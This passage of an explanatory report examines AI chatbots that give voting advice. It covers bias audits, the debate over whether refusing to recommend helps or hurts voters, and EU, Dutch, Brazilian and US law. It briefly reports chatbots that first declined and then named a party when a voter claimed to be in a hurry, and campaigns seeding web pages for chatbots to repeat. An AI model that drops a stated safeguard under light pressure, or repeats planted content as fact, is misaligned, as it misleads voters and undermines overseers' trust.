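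Chatbots can shorten the research that a long ballot requires. The New Republic retells the story of a Baltimore man who spent about 20 hours researching one ballot but only an hour on the next, when Claude summarised every candidate. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, a blog post about voting in California's June 2026 primary, makes the same case for local offices. It argues that AI makes the research so much faster that people who never bothered might start, but it doesn't claim that AI can decide better than a voter. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that critics should consider the alternative, because most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search, but he thinks AI tools are becoming more accurate.

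People with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, according to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Those who do may click on answers at random when they don't understand a statement, Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. In the Californian experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, a chatbot built on the official voter guide made getting informed seem easier to participants who knew less. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the choice at all would therefore probably hurt these voters most.

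A refusal hurts voters more in races where they have no other tool, but chatbots are also least reliable in many of those races. Erikson points out that local candidates get less media coverage and often publish less detailed platforms, so the models have less information about them. Velez expects current tools to favour candidates who are more vocal. In the Dutch municipal test, the chatbots almost never named a specific local party.

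A refusal may also send voters to a less careful chatbot. If Gemini won't answer, a user can ask Grok the same question. Whether refusing protects anyone depends largely on how many people do this, how many give up and how many use a voting tool instead, and those numbers are unknown.

### Explaining without ranking

A chatbot that explains each party's position instead of recommending one can still slant its answer. In the experiments with history summaries, framing shifted readers' opinions even when every fact was correct. In the sample reply above, a chatbot could favour Party A by describing its position on services in detail and its position on taxes only briefly, or by leaving out Party B.

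A chatbot's sources also matter. Bot Mutiny reports that when Dewey Square's researchers asked chatbots about opponents' criticisms of candidates, the answers generally relied on less trustworthy websites. When asked who was winning a race, all the platforms commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on the outcome. Campaigns and political influence operations have also begun writing web pages hoping that chatbots will repeat them. An explanation based on such pages could mislead a voter even if the chatbot recommends no one.

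Auditors can check rankings for bias by counting how often each party comes first and comparing the result with a benchmark. To find bias in an explanation, they have to judge what it emphasises and omits, and reasonable people will disagree about that. A company that replaced rankings with explanations might therefore make its chatbot's bias harder to detect without reducing it.

Zhu advises people to ask about parties instead of asking for a recommendation, because explanations still leave the voter more to decide. People "should never delegate such high-stakes decisions to someone else, let alone a machine", he told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. His objection does not depend on how accurate the advice is. Taken literally, it would also rule out following a friend or the top result in a voting tool without further thought. It is a convincing reason not to obey a chatbot, but a weaker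 reason to stop one from answering, since a voter can ask for a ranking and then question it. Zhu also has doubts about ChatGPT and similar products as teachers in their current form.

Joost van der Burgt of the Dutch authority wants the companies to enforce the limit themselves, as he says they already do for questions about improvised weapons or mental health. The comparison with weapons is weak, because accurate instructions for making one can help someone injure others, whereas accurate voting advice helps the person who asked. Mental health is closer, since a vulnerable person may rely on a bad answer. But a good reply to someone in distress goes beyond refusing and directs them to help, which for a voter would mean a voting tool or an official source.

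Atkinson and Saproza would settle the question by testing how good the advice is. They conclude that Gemini can roughly do the job of a voting tool, but that its biases are extremely difficult to trace and should concern both developers and users. Based on these results, they neither endorse it as a voting adviser nor call for a ban.

On this evidence, the best reply depends on whether a trusted voting tool covers the election. If one does, a chatbot can decline to rank the parties, link to the tool and explain any statement the voter doesn't understand. This takes the voter a few minutes but avoids the skew that the audits found. If none does, a sourced comparison of every candidate on the issues the voter names is more useful than a refusal and less risky than an untested ranking. The chatbot should also say where it lacks information, as ChatGPT did in its conversation with Johnson.

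## What does the law require of chatbots that give voting advice?

So far the law requires very little. The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for AI systems meant to influence how people vote, but those rules start only in December 2027, and it is unclear whether they will cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A second EU law will apply to at least part of ChatGPT from January 2027. The United States has almost no law on the subject.

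### The high-risk category

Annex III of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI that count as *high-risk*, such as hiring and border control. Point 8(b) covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for scheduling rallies.

High-risk systems are legal, but the company that puts one on the market has to meet a set of conditions. A company offering voting advice would have to:

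- identify how the advice could harm voters or an election, and reduce those risks for as long as the product is in use
- check the data used to train and test the system for errors and bias
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- register it in an EU database and report serious incidents

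Authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no required level of accuracy for voting advice and no benchmark for measuring it. Regulators or standards bodies would have to decide whether accurate advice means agreement with a proximity model, and on which issues. Companies in this category assess their own compliance, so high-risk status would not require the independent audits that Erikson proposes.

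### What "intended" means

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on how its provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. On a narrow reading, this definition keeps ordinary chatbots out of the category. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a voting adviser, so a voter who asks it to pick a party is using it outside its stated purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, partly supports this reading. To be high-risk, a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", so a social media feed that happens to include political posts is not high-risk.

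Other passages in the guidelines support a broader reading. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially when they are foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing encourage them.

The Commission also exempts general-purpose systems that have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. Its two examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts, such as how to register or where to find a party's website. This implies that a chatbot that names a party when asked for voting advice could be high-risk.

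The European Partnership for Democracy, a Brussels-based network, reads the draft this way in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), but finds the rule "somewhat buried in the drafting" and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. A company could call the initial refusals in NPR's test a safeguard, while a regulator could reply that most of them failed once the voter claimed to be in a hurry.

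The table applies the draft to several kinds of system.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| StemWijzer or Wahl-O-Mat | Probably not | A questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system |
| Voting tool built on a language model, such as keus.nl | Yes | It recommends parties based on a voter's views |
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | Its purpose is to win votes |
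| Election authority's chatbot on when and where to vote | No | It gives neutral information |
| Chatbot that reliably declines to give voting advice | No | It has a sufficient safeguard |
| Chatbot that declines, then names a party when pressed | Unclear | The draft does not say how reliable a safeguard must be |
| Chatbot that compares parties on the voter's chosen issues | Unclear | It goes beyond basic facts but recommends no one |

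The broad reading fits the draft guidelines better, because exempting chatbots with safeguards would be pointless if the category never covered general-purpose chatbots. It fits the Act itself less well, because the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has relabelled foreseeable misuse as intended use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. According to EPD, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

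Neither reading depends on whether a chatbot changes votes, because the Commission considers a system's purpose rather than its effect. The persuasion experiments would therefore not determine whether a chatbot is high-risk. A voting tool also doesn't have to favour a party to be covered, since the Commission reasons that any personalised recommendation can steer a voter.

Someone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. If the rules had applied in March 2026, Mark Keus would have had those duties for keus.nl, which he built on Anthropic's Claude. The duties could also apply to a safer design in which a language model asks the questions and an ordinary program calculates the ranking. The Commission intends to assess linked components together, so calculating the ranking with an ordinary program would probably not exempt the whole product.

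Large companies could most easily stay out of the category by making their chatbots refuse more reliably to give voting advice. This would hurt voters most in races that no voting tool covers.

### The new starting date

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

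Systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Companies update chatbots so often that this exemption may not last long, although they could dispute whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

### Duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties apply even if no one intended the model for elections, and the EU's AI Office supervises compliance.

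But systemic risks are harms on a very large scale. The EU's code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as one such risk and describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A covert campaign to sway millions of voters would fit that description much better than a chatbot that mistakenly recommends the wrong party to Christian Democrats. An accidental skew could still affect many people, but the duties do not require a company to show that its chatbot's advice suits each voter.

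### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the law.

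Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation requires OpenAI, from January 2027, to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, and to submit to independent audits. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

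The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT also gives many people answers without searching the web, and it is unsettled whether the same duties cover those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including them, because companies must also assess risks from "related systems". If that argument fails, the law could cover a recommendation when ChatGPT looks up the parties' programmes but not when it answers without searching, although the voter may not notice the difference.

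A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. X, which hosts Grok, was already subject to the strictest rules. The ChatGPT decision does not affect Claude or Le Chat, which have no such host platform.

The law lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. This may be its most useful provision for studying voting advice. Researchers could ask how often users seek a recommendation and which parties ChatGPT names, although users' privacy would limit what OpenAI could share.

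The Commission has also issued election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines. According to The Decoder, they recommend basing AI-generated content on reliable sources and making it recognisable to users. Separate guidance on using AI in elections was still being prepared in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Democracy Shield targets AI, disinformation, political safety in pivotal meetings*. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation* describes voluntary commitments as the next step, so this guidance is unlikely to create new duties.

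### The Dutch response

The Dutch government has had to respond to chatbots' voting advice before most of these rules apply. After the data protection authority's audit and the complaints about keus.nl, Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament for the ChristenUnie, asked who could take action. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, replied on 13 March 2026, five days before the municipal elections, that no Dutch authority had the power to act against AI voting tools that give unreliable or opaque information (Bikker and Heerma, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026). An internal note by the Ministerie van BZK had also advised that the ministry could not ban or regulate such tools.

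Heerma explained that voting tools are part of the public debate around elections, where the government has to stay neutral, so it had never taken a role in them. The concern is reasonable, because ministers belong to parties that the tools rank. But Heerma thought that the spread of AI tools was threatening reliability, clarity and transparency, and began examining whether the government could and should help protect them.

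In the meantime, the ministry relied on talks and warnings. By 4 March it had spoken to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026). The electoral council's newsletter asked municipalities to warn residents about AI voting tools, and Heerma advised parties that found mistakes in a tool to contact its maker themselves. That advice can work for a public website like keus.nl, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, because a party cannot see the private conversations in which the chatbot leaves it out.

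Existing supervision of online platforms did not fill the gap. The consumer and market authority (ACM), which coordinates enforcement of the DSA in the Netherlands, handled 26 reports around the parliamentary election and received two around the municipal elections. ACM's review of both elections, *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*, does not mention chatbots. The authority passes information about the largest services to the Commission, their main supervisor.

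Heerma had promised parliament more information in the official evaluation of the elections. The letter of 2 July, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), contains one paragraph on AI voting advice. That paragraph includes no rule, no new power for any authority and no deadline. Heerma writes that the government's role needs more clarity and that the inquiry will continue with the data protection authority and other experts. The inquiry now covers the broader question of how to anchor democratic values in AI applications. In the same letter, Heerma announces legislation and a new organisation to detect foreign disinformation, so the government has moved faster on deliberate interference from abroad than on bad advice from chatbots.

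The next Dutch elections, for the provincial councils and water boards, are on 17 March 2027. The DSA duties will cover at least ChatGPT's search function by then, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until almost nine months later.

### Brazil and the United States

Brazil's rule is much more direct. The country's electoral court bans chatbots from recommending candidates, although chatbots did not reliably follow the ban in the tests described earlier.

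The United States appears to have no federal or state law written for chatbots that give voting advice. Federal election law mainly concerns campaign money and advertising, and most state laws on AI in elections target *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio. California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer because it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. ChatGPT does not pretend to be human, so it can recommend a candidate without breaking that law.

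A ban like Brazil's would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for a newspaper to urge readers on election day to vote a particular way. A ban on chatbot recommendations would restrict the same kind of message, so courts would demand a very strong justification. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content, and honest voting advice would be even harder to ban.

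Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was hearing a lawsuit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's death, and declined to rule at that early stage that the output was protected. Even if courts rule that it is not, companies could claim protection for how they design a chatbot, and users could claim a right to receive information.

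Narrower laws, such as a ban on knowingly giving voters a false election date, would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Existing consumer protection law could also apply if a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while deliberately slanting its answers. Neither kind of law would prevent the unintentional bias that the audits found.
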